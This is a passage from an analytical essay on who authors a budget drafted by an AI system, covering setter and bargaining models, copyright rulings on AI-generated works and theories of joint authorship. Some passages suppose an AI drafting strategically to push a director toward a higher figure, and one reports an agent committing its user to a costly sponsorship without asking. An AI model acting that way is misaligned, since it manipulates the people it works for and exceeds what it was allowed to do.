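The second vote could raise spending. Suppose the system estimates that the director wants either 30 or 50, with 30 three times as likely. If it can make only one offer, it does best with 40, which either director would accept. If it can make two, it can start with 60. A director who wants 50 accepts, since 60 is no further from her ideal than the 40 she would get by waiting. A director who wants 30 refuses and then accepts 40. The average budget rises from 40 to 45, and neither director is any better off. Evdokimov suggests that this could make school budgets higher in New York than in New Jersey, where a contingency plan follows the first defeat.

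An uncertain proposer may also gain by offering a choice. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden found in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that a single offer is typically not the proposer's best option, and that the best menu may even include the other side's first choice. In one of their examples, a prosecutor lets a jury consider manslaughter as well as murder, in case it would otherwise acquit. A choice of several AI drafts may therefore give the director real power over the figure, even if the system offers them only to improve its chances of approval.

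The director is in a safer position than a board that votes by majority. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who makes a series of proposals. Each one that passes becomes the new fallback, and only the last result takes effect. The preprint, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), works through an example with four policies, which could be four budgets called W, X, Y and Z. Last year's budget is Z. The system ranks them in alphabetical order, with W the best, and three trustees rank them as follows.

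| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Trustee 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Trustee 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three trustees prefer last year's Z to W, yet with three rounds of voting the system gets W by proposing Y, then X, then W, each of which passes. The trustees know that passing Y in the first round will eventually lead to W, and that rejecting it will lead to X. Trustees 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. They cannot keep Z, because in any final vote with Z as the fallback, the system would propose Y, and Trustees 2 and 3 would pass it.

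Ali, Bernheim and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the proposer always gets its favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. In their standard model, this condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, as a budget with many lines does. Earlier work found that endless reconsideration severely limits the proposer's power, so the proposer needs a final deadline. The result for budgets with many lines also depends on nobody having a veto. A director whose consent is necessary can refuse any series of drafts that would leave her worse off than last year's budget.

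### Whether power over the figure is authorship

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The setter model may fit an AI system even less well. A language model that drafts 90 has probably not calculated the most the director will accept. It may have made a mistake, and next year it may draft 35.

The director has the same options whether the system missed her ideal on purpose or by accident. If she can only say yes or no, a bad draft can leave her as much as 30 points from her ideal. If she can also edit, and editing is as bad for her as being 10 points off, she never loses more than 10. The right to edit adds nothing when the draft is less than 10 points off, but it reduces her loss by 20 points when the draft is 90. A system could also arrive at 80 without scheming, if its developers rewarded it for both higher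 figures and approvals.

The objection does show that someone can have more power over the content and still get a worse result. A director who can only say yes or no to an honest system that errs by five points gets 55. A director who can edit at a cost of 10, but faces a system that anticipates her, gets 60. The second director has more power but a worse budget. Someone who holds this view has to say that the second budget is still more the director's own. That seems right to me as an account of authorship, although she might prefer to be in the first director's position.

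A harder objection is that the model fixes the director's preference at 50 before she sees any draft, whereas people often find out what they want by reacting to something. Suppose she starts with a vague idea of about half, reads a draft that proposes 80 and gives reasons, and changes it to 65. The result is exactly what she wants now, but 15 points from what she wanted at first.

A defender of this view can answer that uncertainty makes the right to edit more valuable. A director who can try 50, see which posts that figure would cut and move to 55 works out her ideal figure as she goes. If she could only approve or reject the draft, she would learn only whether she prefers 80 to 20. This is a good reason to want the right to edit, but it leaves open which of her wishes we should measure her power against. If the system supplied both the draft and the reasons that changed her mind, her power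 over the figure may partly reflect the system's influence on her.

Influence is also probably not enough for authorship. A novelist who knows that her publisher rejects unhappy endings may finish her book with a wedding. The publisher had power over the ending but did not write it. A donor who would withdraw if the programme's share fell below 40 has power over the charity's budget, but we would not call the donor its author. The director's influence can be just as remote. While she was on holiday, a system could draft 80 because it had inferred from old budgets that she would refuse 90.

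The defender can reply that the only power that counts is the power to bring about a figure by choosing it. A director who can only say yes or no can choose between 80 and 20, while one who can edit freely can choose any figure from 0 to 100. What the system infers while the director is on holiday then adds nothing to her authorship. The donor still has some power of this kind, but much less than a director who can edit.

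Suppose two directors can both edit freely, and both end up with 50. One spends a week working out the figure and types it in herself, while the other finds it already in the draft and approves it in a second. Both could have chosen any figure, so even this narrower version implies that the budget belongs equally to each, although only the first contributed anything to it.

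## The view that authorship is what a person contributes

One of those two directors worked out the 50 and typed it in, and the other found it in the draft. If authorship is what a person contributes, the first director is the author of that figure and the second is the author of nothing in the budget. On this view, neither gains authorship from changes she could have made but didn't.

Copyright law applies this rule in great detail, because judges settling rival claims to a work must decide who contributed which parts. In the United States, copyright begins with the person who originates the expression in a work, and effort cannot replace originality. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone company's directory, although compiling them had taken work. The company had not created the names and numbers and had only alphabetized them. By the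 same reasoning, the first director's week of calculations gives her authorship only through what it added to the budget.

The U.S. Copyright Office extended this rule to AI in guidance issued in March 2023. Applicants for copyright registration must disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and describe their own contribution. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, and each registration covered only the human part. The test is whether a human author determined enough of the output's expressive elements, according to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

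### What counts as adding something

People can contribute before the system drafts anything. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and gave the drawing to an AI image generator, with a prompt for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head. The picture, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the arrangement of the stems and the placement of the four leaves. Kashtanova did not claim copyright in the realistic depth, lighting and shadows that the system added. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the picture in March 2023, but only for the human drawing that remained clearly perceptible in it and separable from the rest.

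Ankit Sahni had less success with *Suryast*. He gave an AI painting app one of his own photographs and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board refused registration in December 2023 because the output did not clearly show his photograph and he had too little control over how the app transformed it. India had registered the same picture in 2020 with the app as co-author, then issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later. Sahni sued over the American refusal in May 2026, according to *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

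Suppose the charity's director gives the system two pages she has written about the charity's priorities. If three of her paragraphs appear in the draft, she is the author of those paragraphs even if she approves the draft unchanged. If the system follows only the general spirit of her pages, she is in Sahni's position. Her pages might have shaped every figure in the budget without leaving a sentence anyone could recognise as hers, and a test of visible contribution would miss that influence.

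Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined Kashtanova's text with images generated by Midjourney. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office limited the book's registration to the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, because it found that Kashtanova was not the author of the images. Kashtanova had retouched the heroine's lips in one image, but the Office found the change too slight to count as authorship.

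Newer tools let people work on one part of an image at a time. In a Midjourney demonstration, a user generates a picture with the prompt "meadow trail lithograph", draws around part of it, and asks for a "meadow stream lithograph" there. She decides where the stream goes and which version to keep, though she doesn't draw it, and she can then repeat the process elsewhere in the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the result is original enough for copyright depends on the case. In early 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture that Kent Keirsey built region by region from generated material. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of that material.

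The Copyright Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, because it considers the selection necessarily trivial. It relies on a congressional report that lists the words and music of a song, and a set of three one-act plays, among its examples of too few elements.

Arithmetic helps explain the threshold. Three plays can appear in only six orders, while twelve can appear in about 479 million. If the director has three AI drafts and takes each of the programme's figure, the reserves policy and the staffing plan from whichever draft she likes, she is choosing among 27 possible budgets. Another director could easily pick the same one, and giving the first a legal right to prevent that would remove a noticeable part of everyone's options. With twenty sections instead of three, there would be about 3.5 billion possibilities. Having many possibilities is not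 enough, though, since the directory in *Feist* listed thousands of people in an order that anyone would have used.

The rule doesn't fit deletions well. A 2023 Korean government guide, as the U.S. Copyright Office summarises it, treats deleting AI material like modifying or adding to it, and protects only the part the person changed. But a deletion leaves nothing on the page to protect, except perhaps the selection of what remains. If the director strikes the second site from the draft, the people who would have used it lose it because of her, even though no sentence in the budget is hers.

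### Writing lines without having the last word

Someone who amends an AI draft does much the same work as an editor or a junior collaborator, and courts have often had to decide when such people become co-authors. The decision has large consequences in the United States because joint authors own equal shares of the copyright unless they agree otherwise, even if one wrote far more than the other.

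In *Childress v. Taylor* (1991), the actress Clarice Taylor wanted to play the comedian Jackie "Moms" Mabley and persuaded the playwright Alice Childress to write the play. Taylor supplied research, including the detail that Mabley called all her pianists Luther, and suggested a Harlem street scene. Childress wrote the script. After they fell out, Taylor claimed to be a joint author. The federal appeals court in New York held that a joint author must contribute material that could be copyrighted on its own, and that both people must intend to be joint authors. Taylor had given helpful advice of the kind a cast or producer might offer, and nothing showed that Childress had meant to share authorship.

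The court's reasoning applies closely to people who amend drafts. Editors often add copyrightable sentences to a writer's manuscript, and both intend those sentences to become part of a single book. Yet few editors, and even fewer writers, expect the editor to become a joint author. Without the requirement that both intend joint authorship, many editors could claim half the copyright.

*Thomson v. Larson* (1998) concerned a collaborator who had contributed protectable material. A New York theatre paid Lynn Thomson $2,000 to work as a dramaturg, or script adviser, helping Jonathan Larson revise his musical *Rent*. Larson died before the show became a success, and Thomson asked for 16 per cent of the author's royalties. The trial judge found that some lines had come from her word for word, and that they were probably more than trivial. She still lost, and the appeals court upheld the decision.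 Larson had kept the final say over the script, and had described himself as its author and her as its dramaturg. The court did not decide whether Thomson owned her own lines, because she had not raised that claim at trial.

A federal appeals court in California put even more weight on control in *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000). Jefri Aalmuhammed advised on Islam for Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. He rewrote passages of the script, created at least two scenes with new characters and coached actors on the set. The judges accepted that he had contributed copyrightable material, but held that he was not an author of the film. Lee did not have to accept any of his recommendations, and they could improve the film only if Lee adopted them.

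These decisions distinguish contributing to a work from controlling it, and they seem to favour the charity's director. Like Lee, she has control, because the system may write most of the budget but she need not accept any of it. However, Larson had spent years writing *Rent*, and Lee had directed the film and worked on its screenplay. The courts used control to choose between people who had all contributed something, and did not award authorship to anyone for only approving other people's work. An AI draft involves no second person, so there is no such choice to make. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that an AI system cannot be a joint author, partly because it cannot intend to merge its output with the user's contribution. Under American law, the system's part of the budget therefore belongs to nobody, and the director's power to approve or reject it does not make her its author.

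English courts give less weight to who has the final say. *Kogan v. Martin* concerned the screenplay of the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. Nicholas Martin wrote it while he was in a relationship with Julia Kogan, an opera singer, who contributed musical knowledge and ideas for the characters and story. A judge decided in 2017 that Martin was the sole author. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in 2019, holding that it is never enough to ask who did the writing. It also held that having the final say does not automatically make someone the only author, although the extra work of making those choices deserves credit when the court divides the copyright. At the second trial, in 2021, the judge awarded Kogan 20 per cent of the copyright.

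The English approach is closer to the idea that people author what they contribute. Under it, someone can get credit for a small contribution without being treated as an equal partner. The power to decide the final text counts as a contribution to the extent that using it takes work. A director who considered forty of the system's suggestions and rejected thirty would get some credit for that, on top of the credit for what she wrote. A director who clicked "accept all" would get almost no credit for doing so, even though she had the same power to reject suggestions.

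### When an instruction is a contribution

A person can also change a draft by telling the system what to change, and legal systems differ on whether that makes her the author of the result. They mostly agree about works in which no human had a part. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture that he said a system he built, the Creativity Machine, had made by itself. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026, without comment. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) adds that the Court remains free to consider the requirement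 in a later case.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture Jason Allen made with Midjourney, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He entered more than 600 prompts, according to the law firm McBrayer, and then edited the picture himself. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers argued that he had picked the output he liked best and modestly revised it with Photoshop and upscaling software.

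Allen could have tried to register only his own edits. The Office asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated and denied registration after he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. He sued in September 2024, and the court in Colorado had not ruled by 28 May 2026, the date of Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*

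In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing case about the image made with about 150 prompts, Li generated a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and Liu used it without permission to illustrate a poem online. The court sided with Li because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his personal expression. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts, and it did not make the prompts themselves protected works. A Shanghai court denied copyright to six sets of prompts for Art Nouveau pictures of jellyfish, butterflies and other fantasy subjects, according to National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026).

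Japan's 2024 guidelines fall between the Chinese and American approaches. They call for a case-by-case assessment of the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, the user's selection among outputs, and any later human additions and corrections. Korea's approach is closer to the American one. Its guide requires a creative human contribution to the form of expression, though it also allows a person to register a creative arrangement of AI material. In December 2023, Korea reportedly registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a film made with AI, on the basis of human editing.

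These differences matter even for very short instructions. In *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, Brumfiel (2026) describes a legal dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character that looks like a cartoon stick and whose creator used seven prompts.

British law can treat someone as an author even if they contributed no expression. Under a 1988 statute, if a computer-generated work has no human author, its author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. A director who set up the system and asked it for a budget might be the legal author of a text she never changed. The British government reviewed the rule in 2021 and 2022 and found no case that applied it to AI. Because the rule makes a person the author only when a work has no human author, it works better as a way of assigning ownership than as an account of authorship.

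Countries that require a creative contribution disagree mainly about how much of the work an instruction determines. The US Copyright Office found that prompts alone give a user too little control, but it accepted that a future system might follow a user so closely that the system's own part became mechanical. American courts already apply this reasoning to human helpers, who do not become authors by mechanically carrying out another person's expression. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who directed a printer's staff as they assembled his map could therefore be its author.

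The director can already have that degree of control over a budget figure. If she writes "set the programme's share to 50 and take the difference from publicity", the system has nothing to interpret. She contributes as much as if she had typed the figures herself, and she should get the same credit for the 50, provided that the system did as she asked. If she writes "make this more cautious", she contributes an aim, but the system still chooses the figures. Her contribution depends on how much her instruction leaves open.

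### From pictures to budgets

Copyright shows how to separate one person's additions from the rest of a work, but it excludes much of what matters in a budget. American copyright does not protect ideas, procedures, systems or methods of operation, however original they are. The decision to close a site and open a helpline is an idea. Copyright may protect a paragraph that describes the decision, but other charities can make the same decision and describe it in their own words.

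The table compares what the director would own in the text under American copyright with what she would add to the charity's decision. It assumes the system wrote everything else.

| What she does | Her copyright in the text | What she adds to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the draft unchanged | None | Nothing |
| Strikes the second site | Probably none | The charity will not open the site |
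| Takes three parts from three drafts | Usually none | A combination that no draft contained |
| Types 50 over the 90 | None, because copyright does not protect a bare number | The programme's share |
| Rewrites every paragraph for tone | Her new wording | Nothing |

Most of these results are opposite. The law has good reason for this, because copyright lets its owner stop other people from using the protected material. If the first charity to give half its free funds to one programme could own that choice, it could stop every other charity from making it. Protecting combinations of two or three elements would cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Authorship of a decision carries no such right, so there is no need to disregard the director's small or unoriginal changes. Even a small change can matter, since a single figure may be the most important thing in a forty-page budget.

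The requirement of originality is also too strict for decisions. Suppose a trustee suggested 50 and the director put it into the budget. In copyright, someone who copies another person's material does not become its author. But people who run organisations constantly take ideas from colleagues, consultants and rivals, and their decisions would hardly ever be their own if they had to invent every part. For a decision, it seems better to credit a person with whatever she adds to the draft, wherever she found it. The director is then the author of the 50 as part of the charity's decision, although the trustee thought of it first.

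Even this broader rule gives an odd result when a person agrees with the draft. Suppose the director spends a week working out that the programme's share should be 50, then opens the draft, finds the same figure and leaves it alone. Under the rule, she is not its author. If the draft had contained 51, she would have changed it to 50 and become its author, although her week of thinking would have been the same. The rule also gives her a reason to make pointless changes. She could change the share to 51 just to count as its author, even though she thinks 50 is slightly better.

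Copyright offers a partial answer, because independent creators can each be the author of identical work. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and composed it afresh would be an author. If the director wrote down her 50 before opening the draft, she is the author of her own proposal, which happens to match the system's. She could have put that proposal into effect without the AI draft, so the match need not count against her. This helps a director who reached her own figure first, but not one who saw 50 in the draft and only then decided it was right, even if she checked it just as carefully.

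Contributions also become hard to separate once each side has answered the other. Suppose the system counters the director's 50 with 65, citing staff contracts that the charity can't yet end, and this persuades her to settle on 60. Neither draft contained that figure, and she typed it herself, so under the rule she is its author. But she arrived at 60 only because the system objected to 50 and she refused to accept 65. Dividing the ten-point change between them would ignore that each was responding to a reason or figure the other had put forward.

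## The view that authorship comes from exchange

On the exchange view, the director and the system made the 60 together, and it is a mistake to ask which of its points belong to whom. A text has joint authors when each side can make proposals, must answer the other's, and may change its position because of the answer.

A counterproposal therefore gives the director a different kind of authorship than an edit does. If she changes the 90 to 50 and closes the file, there has been no exchange, so the 50 is hers alone and the rest of the budget is the system's. If she and the system argue through the whole budget, she can claim a share in all of it, including paragraphs she never touched, because they survived her objections, but she can no longer claim to be the sole author of any part.

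### Acting together and writing together

Philosophers of joint action try to explain how doing something together differs from acting side by side. Michael Bratman's answer, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) and the book *Shared Agency* (2014), starts from plans. Suppose two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all red, the other all blue, and neither will compromise. Bratman would not call this cooperation. Their *sub-plans*, the detailed plans for carrying out the shared aim, do not *mesh*, because no way of painting the house would satisfy both. The painters may start with different colours in mind, as long as each intends that they end up with compatible plans, which gives them a reason to bargain.

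Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, sets out five conditions from Bratman's book. Each person intends that they act together, through both people's intentions and through sub-plans that mesh. Each believes that these intentions will succeed if they last, and that each person's intention depends on the other's. The intentions do in fact depend on each other. All of this is common knowledge between them. Finally, they carry out the activity through *mutual responsiveness*, each adjusting her plans and actions to the other's.

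A director who wants 50 but approves 75 because the alternative is 20 has dropped her plan rather than meshed it with the system's. If she sends back 50 with reasons and the system returns 65 with the contracts, both positions have moved towards each other.

Bratman offered his conditions as sufficient for acting together, and Ludwig doubts that people need most of them. Two followers of Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest can sing a duet together even if neither would help the other who faltered. Saboteurs who agree never to contact each other can still carry out a joint mission. Sue and Jake can paint a house together even if Jake misunderstands the plan and starts at the wrong spot. But somebody had already written the singers' score and the saboteurs' plan. Authorship concerns that earlier stage, and people still deciding on a plan need to respond to each other much more than people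 carrying one out.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies Bratman's conditions to legal liability for AI agents and gives an example of sub-plans that failed to mesh. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent was pursuing an aim Heyneman had chosen, but it chose an expensive way to achieve it without asking him.

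The philosopher Paisley Livingston used Bratman's theory to explain how several people can be authors of one artwork. In the reconstruction Trogdon (2024) gives in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, an author intends to make a work with certain artistic properties, and this intention helps produce the work in a way that makes her ultimately responsible for it, at least in part. Co-authors have such an intention collectively. A technician who helps an artist with a print makes many decisions but is only a contributor, because the technician's intentions serve the artist's. Trogdon adds that even a technician who came to embrace the artist's whole plan for the print would not be its author. A director who reads a finished AI draft and sincerely embraces its plan seems similar to that technician.

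A work can also have many contributors and no author. The James Bond spoof *Casino Royale* (1967) had seven directors and twelve screenwriters. The directors filmed separate episodes and were told not to communicate with each other, and hardly anyone except the producer saw a complete script. Trogdon argues that the film may have no author. A charity could produce a budget in the same way if a different AI agent drafted each section without seeing the others and a busy director combined the sections.

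Bacharach and Tollefsen (2010), in *We Did It*, wanted a sharper line between contributors and co-authors. They thought that Berys Gaut's account counted too many people as co-authors and that Bratman's theory did not fit the variety of contemporary collaborations, so they turned to Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment. On Trogdon's reading, co-authors commit themselves as a body to making a work by a particular process, and a member of the group can be an author without personally intending the work. Gilbert's theory earlier supported the claim that Jane's "That's fine" was enough for a joint decision. Its result is stricter here because the commitment has to help produce the text. Someone who joins after the text is finished can commit to carrying it out, but it is too late for her to commit to writing it.

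Darren Hudson Hick put less weight on what collaborators intend together. In *Authorship, Co-Authorship, and Multiple Authorship* (2014), he held that an author has ultimate responsibility for a work's form and content, which comes from the power to select and arrange its elements. Contributors to an encyclopedia are each responsible only for their own entry, so the encyclopedia has multiple authors, while two people who write an article with no separable parts are both responsible for all of it, so they are co-authors. Hick's main case was *Micro*, a novel Michael Crichton left unfinished when he died and Richard Preston completed. Leading theories implied that Crichton was either not an author of *Micro* or not a co-author, and Hick found both conclusions hard to believe.

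*Micro* is a serious problem for the view that joint authorship always requires exchange, since Crichton could not answer anything Preston wrote. It gives less support to the claim that a director who only approves a draft is an author, because Preston wrote a large part of the book. It does support the claim of a director who can edit freely. She can select and arrange everything in the budget, so on Hick's account she may be responsible for all of it without any reply from the system.

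### What the right to counter is worth

Economists have measured how much a person gains from being able to make an offer of her own. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide £100, and a responder either accepts the division or leaves both of them with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder will accept £1, so the proposer offers £1, and the responder gets almost nothing despite being able to veto any division. Since Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran the game in 1982, proposers have typically offered 40 to 50 per cent, and responders have often turned down offers below 20 per cent.

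In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein changed one rule. The responder may refuse an offer and make her own, the first proposer may refuse that and make another, and so on without limit. Delay makes the money worth less, so with a *discount factor* of 0.9, £100 in the next round is worth £90 now.

Let *x* be the share that a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and keeps *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* to her now. The proposer must therefore offer her 0.9*x*, and the two shares have to add up to the whole:

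*x* + 0.9*x* = 1, so *x* = 1/1.9

The proposer keeps about 53 per cent, and the responder gets 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent. She accepts at once and never makes a counteroffer, but the right to make one has raised her share from almost nothing to nearly half.

A limit on the number of rounds makes the outcome depend heavily on who makes the final offer. If there are two rounds, the responder makes the final offer and could keep practically everything, so the proposer has to give her 90 per cent at the start. If there are three, the first proposer also makes the final offer, and the responder gets only 9 per cent.

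The charity's budget works similarly. Suppose last year's 20 stays in force until the director and the system agree, and both multiply the value of any improvement over it by 0.9 for each round of delay. With take-it-or-leave-it offers, the system drafts 80. With alternating offers, it opens at 53. If the director refused 53, she could propose 50 in the next round, and the system would accept because three more points would not justify another delay. For her, 50 is a 30-point improvement on last year's budget, but waiting a round reduces its value to 27. A budget of 53 gives her the same 27 points of improvement now.

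This result assumes that both sides discount delay at the same rate. However, a director may have a deadline, while software can keep redrafting. If the system's discount factor is 0.99 and hers is still 0.9, its opening draft rises from 53 to about 75. The right to counter then improves her result by only about five points over the right to refuse, while the right to edit freely would still get her 50.

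The right to counter is worth even less if the other side can ignore the counterproposal. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), Fuad Ali had a language model play three representatives who each wanted the most points for their own group. One could request a plan, another chose the only plan that went to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second representative requested a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead put forward a plan giving them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative vetoed it, so the groups got 41, 42 and 42.

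Across 60 such games, the representative with the veto always requested a plan that would benefit all three groups. Such a plan passed in only six. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. A model played every part, so the experiment does not show how people would have fared. Still, a record of votes can mislead, since the party that seemed to block a deal had asked for a better one every time. A director who types her objections into a comment box is in the same position if the system may redraft without addressing them.

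There is also little exchange when an opponent gives way too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same trading game to 216 people and to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People and models played in separate games. In the version of medium difficulty, people achieved 59 per cent of the possible gains from trade and the language models up to 62 per cent. GPT-4o made cautious, generous offers that the other players mostly accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer and met more refusals. On the exchange view, this difference matters even though the results were nearly equal, because refusals and revised offers are a large part of what makes an agreement joint.

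### Offers, counteroffers and a firm first offer

In English contract law, a counteroffer rejects the first offer and replaces it. In June 1840 Wrench offered to sell Hyde a farm for £1,000. Hyde offered £950. Wrench refused, and Hyde then wrote that he would pay the £1,000. In *Hyde v. Wrench* (1840), the court held that they had no contract. Hyde had rejected the original offer by offering £950, and he could not revive it by accepting it later.

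The rule protects both sides because a seller who hears £950 knows that his offer at £1,000 is no longer open and he can deal with somebody else, and neither side is bound to terms it did not accept. The rule also reverses the roles, so once Hyde had named his price, Wrench could accept or refuse it. Merely asking about terms does not end the original offer. In *Stevenson, Jaques & Co. v. McLean* (1880), iron buyers asked whether the seller would allow delivery over two months, and the court held that they could still accept his original offer. American law has the same general rule, though either side can make clear that the first offer stays open, and the rules for sales of goods are looser.

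Countering an AI draft rarely carries Hyde's risk. The director can propose 50, read the reply, and still approve the system's 90 an hour later. She can therefore explore more freely than Hyde could, and her counterproposal commits her to less because she gives up nothing by making it.

American labour law offers a closer parallel to an AI system that drafts well but will not change its draft. After a damaging strike in 1946, General Electric adopted a new way of negotiating, known as "Boulwarism" after its vice president Lemuel Boulware. The company found out what its workers wanted, studied its costs and competitors, and made one complete offer. It announced that it was holding nothing back for haggling and would change the offer only if the union produced new facts. It also advertised the offer heavily to the workers. A careful AI system does much the same when it studies a client's needs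 and presents a finished draft.

The International Union of Electrical Workers complained about General Electric's conduct in the 1960 negotiations, which ended in a failed three-week strike. In 1964 the National Labor Relations Board found that the company had not bargained in good faith. The company had withheld information, tried to bypass the national union by dealing with its local branches, and presented an insurance proposal as take it or leave it. The Board also condemned the approach as a whole because, in its view, the company had tried to deal with the union through the employees instead of dealing with the employees through the union.

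The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the Board's decision in 1969. The judges objected to the way General Electric had combined take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about its firmness that it could no longer change its position. One of its negotiators had told the union that the company would look ridiculous if it changed the offer after telling employees it was final. The ruling did not forbid firm first offers, and under the express terms of the labour statute neither side has to agree to a proposal or make a concession. Judge Henry Friendly partially dissented because he thought the ruling put legitimate firmness at risk.

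The union could refuse the offer and did. The terms may well have been reasonable, but the union had no chance of changing them by argument. The judges were protecting collective bargaining, not deciding who wrote a wage agreement, but their distinction is useful for AI drafts. A system can answer the director without giving way. It could consider her figure of 50, explain why the contracts matter and keep the figure at 65. But if its instructions forbid any share below 75, even a long and considerate reply is only a courtesy.

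### One draft and several critics

People can also shape a text by criticising it, without making counterproposals or writing any of it. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury described the *one-text procedure*. A mediator asks each side about its interests, writes a rough draft that nobody is committed to, and asks both sides what is wrong with it. The mediator keeps rewriting the draft and asking for more criticism until it seems impossible to improve. The parties then make their only decision, which is whether to accept the final text. Criticising a draft is easier than making a concession, and nobody has to defend an opening position.

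Fisher and Ury's main example was the meeting at Camp David in September 1978, where President Jimmy Carter's team mediated between Egypt and Israel. Over thirteen days the Americans went through about 23 drafts before they had one they were ready to recommend, and both countries accepted it. The talks didn't follow the procedure exactly, since Egyptian and Israeli lawyers also worked on some of the wording with Carter.

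At the end of the Camp David talks, the leaders of Egypt and Israel had the same formal choice as a director who can only accept or reject a draft. But their objections had shaped every draft, so it would be odd to say that the accords were Carter's and that the two governments had merely consented to them. Looking for each side's own sentences in the text would miss most of this influence, which makes Camp David one of the best cases for the exchange view.

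Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* follows a similar procedure with AI as the mediator. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, mostly in groups of about five.

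Each person first writes a short opinion in private. One language model turns the opinions into many candidate group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the leading candidates. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements, which the members rank before choosing between the winning original statement and the winning revised one.

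The members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. This well-known result is weak evidence about exchange, because the human mediators' statements did not go through a round of criticism.

The results on revision are more relevant. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether this was only because the revision came later and they had worked for it, the researchers ran another 50 groups, with 245 people, in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system used them for only some of the new statements. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms. Everyone had the same chance to object, so the difference came from whether the system used what they wrote.

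Criticism also gave minority views more weight. Members in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement over the whole process, whereas groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not move. In 67 per cent of rounds, members said the final group statement, which they had not written, expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did, although endorsing a statement is not the same as being its author.

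The Habermas Machine allows much less exchange than Camp David did. Members criticise the draft only once and never speak to each other, so *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the process as a very controlled form of deliberation. Much of the exchange also takes place inside the system, as a simulated vote based on members' predicted preferences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that this vote contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. They suggest showing people the system's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes, but warn that people might exaggerate their opinions to pull the draft their way. They regard the machine's statements as proposals that participants can criticise, refine and finally approve or reject.

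Other critics object to the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is not the goal of discussion. Palomo Hernández argues that choices about training data and how to combine opinions already contain a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* holds that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

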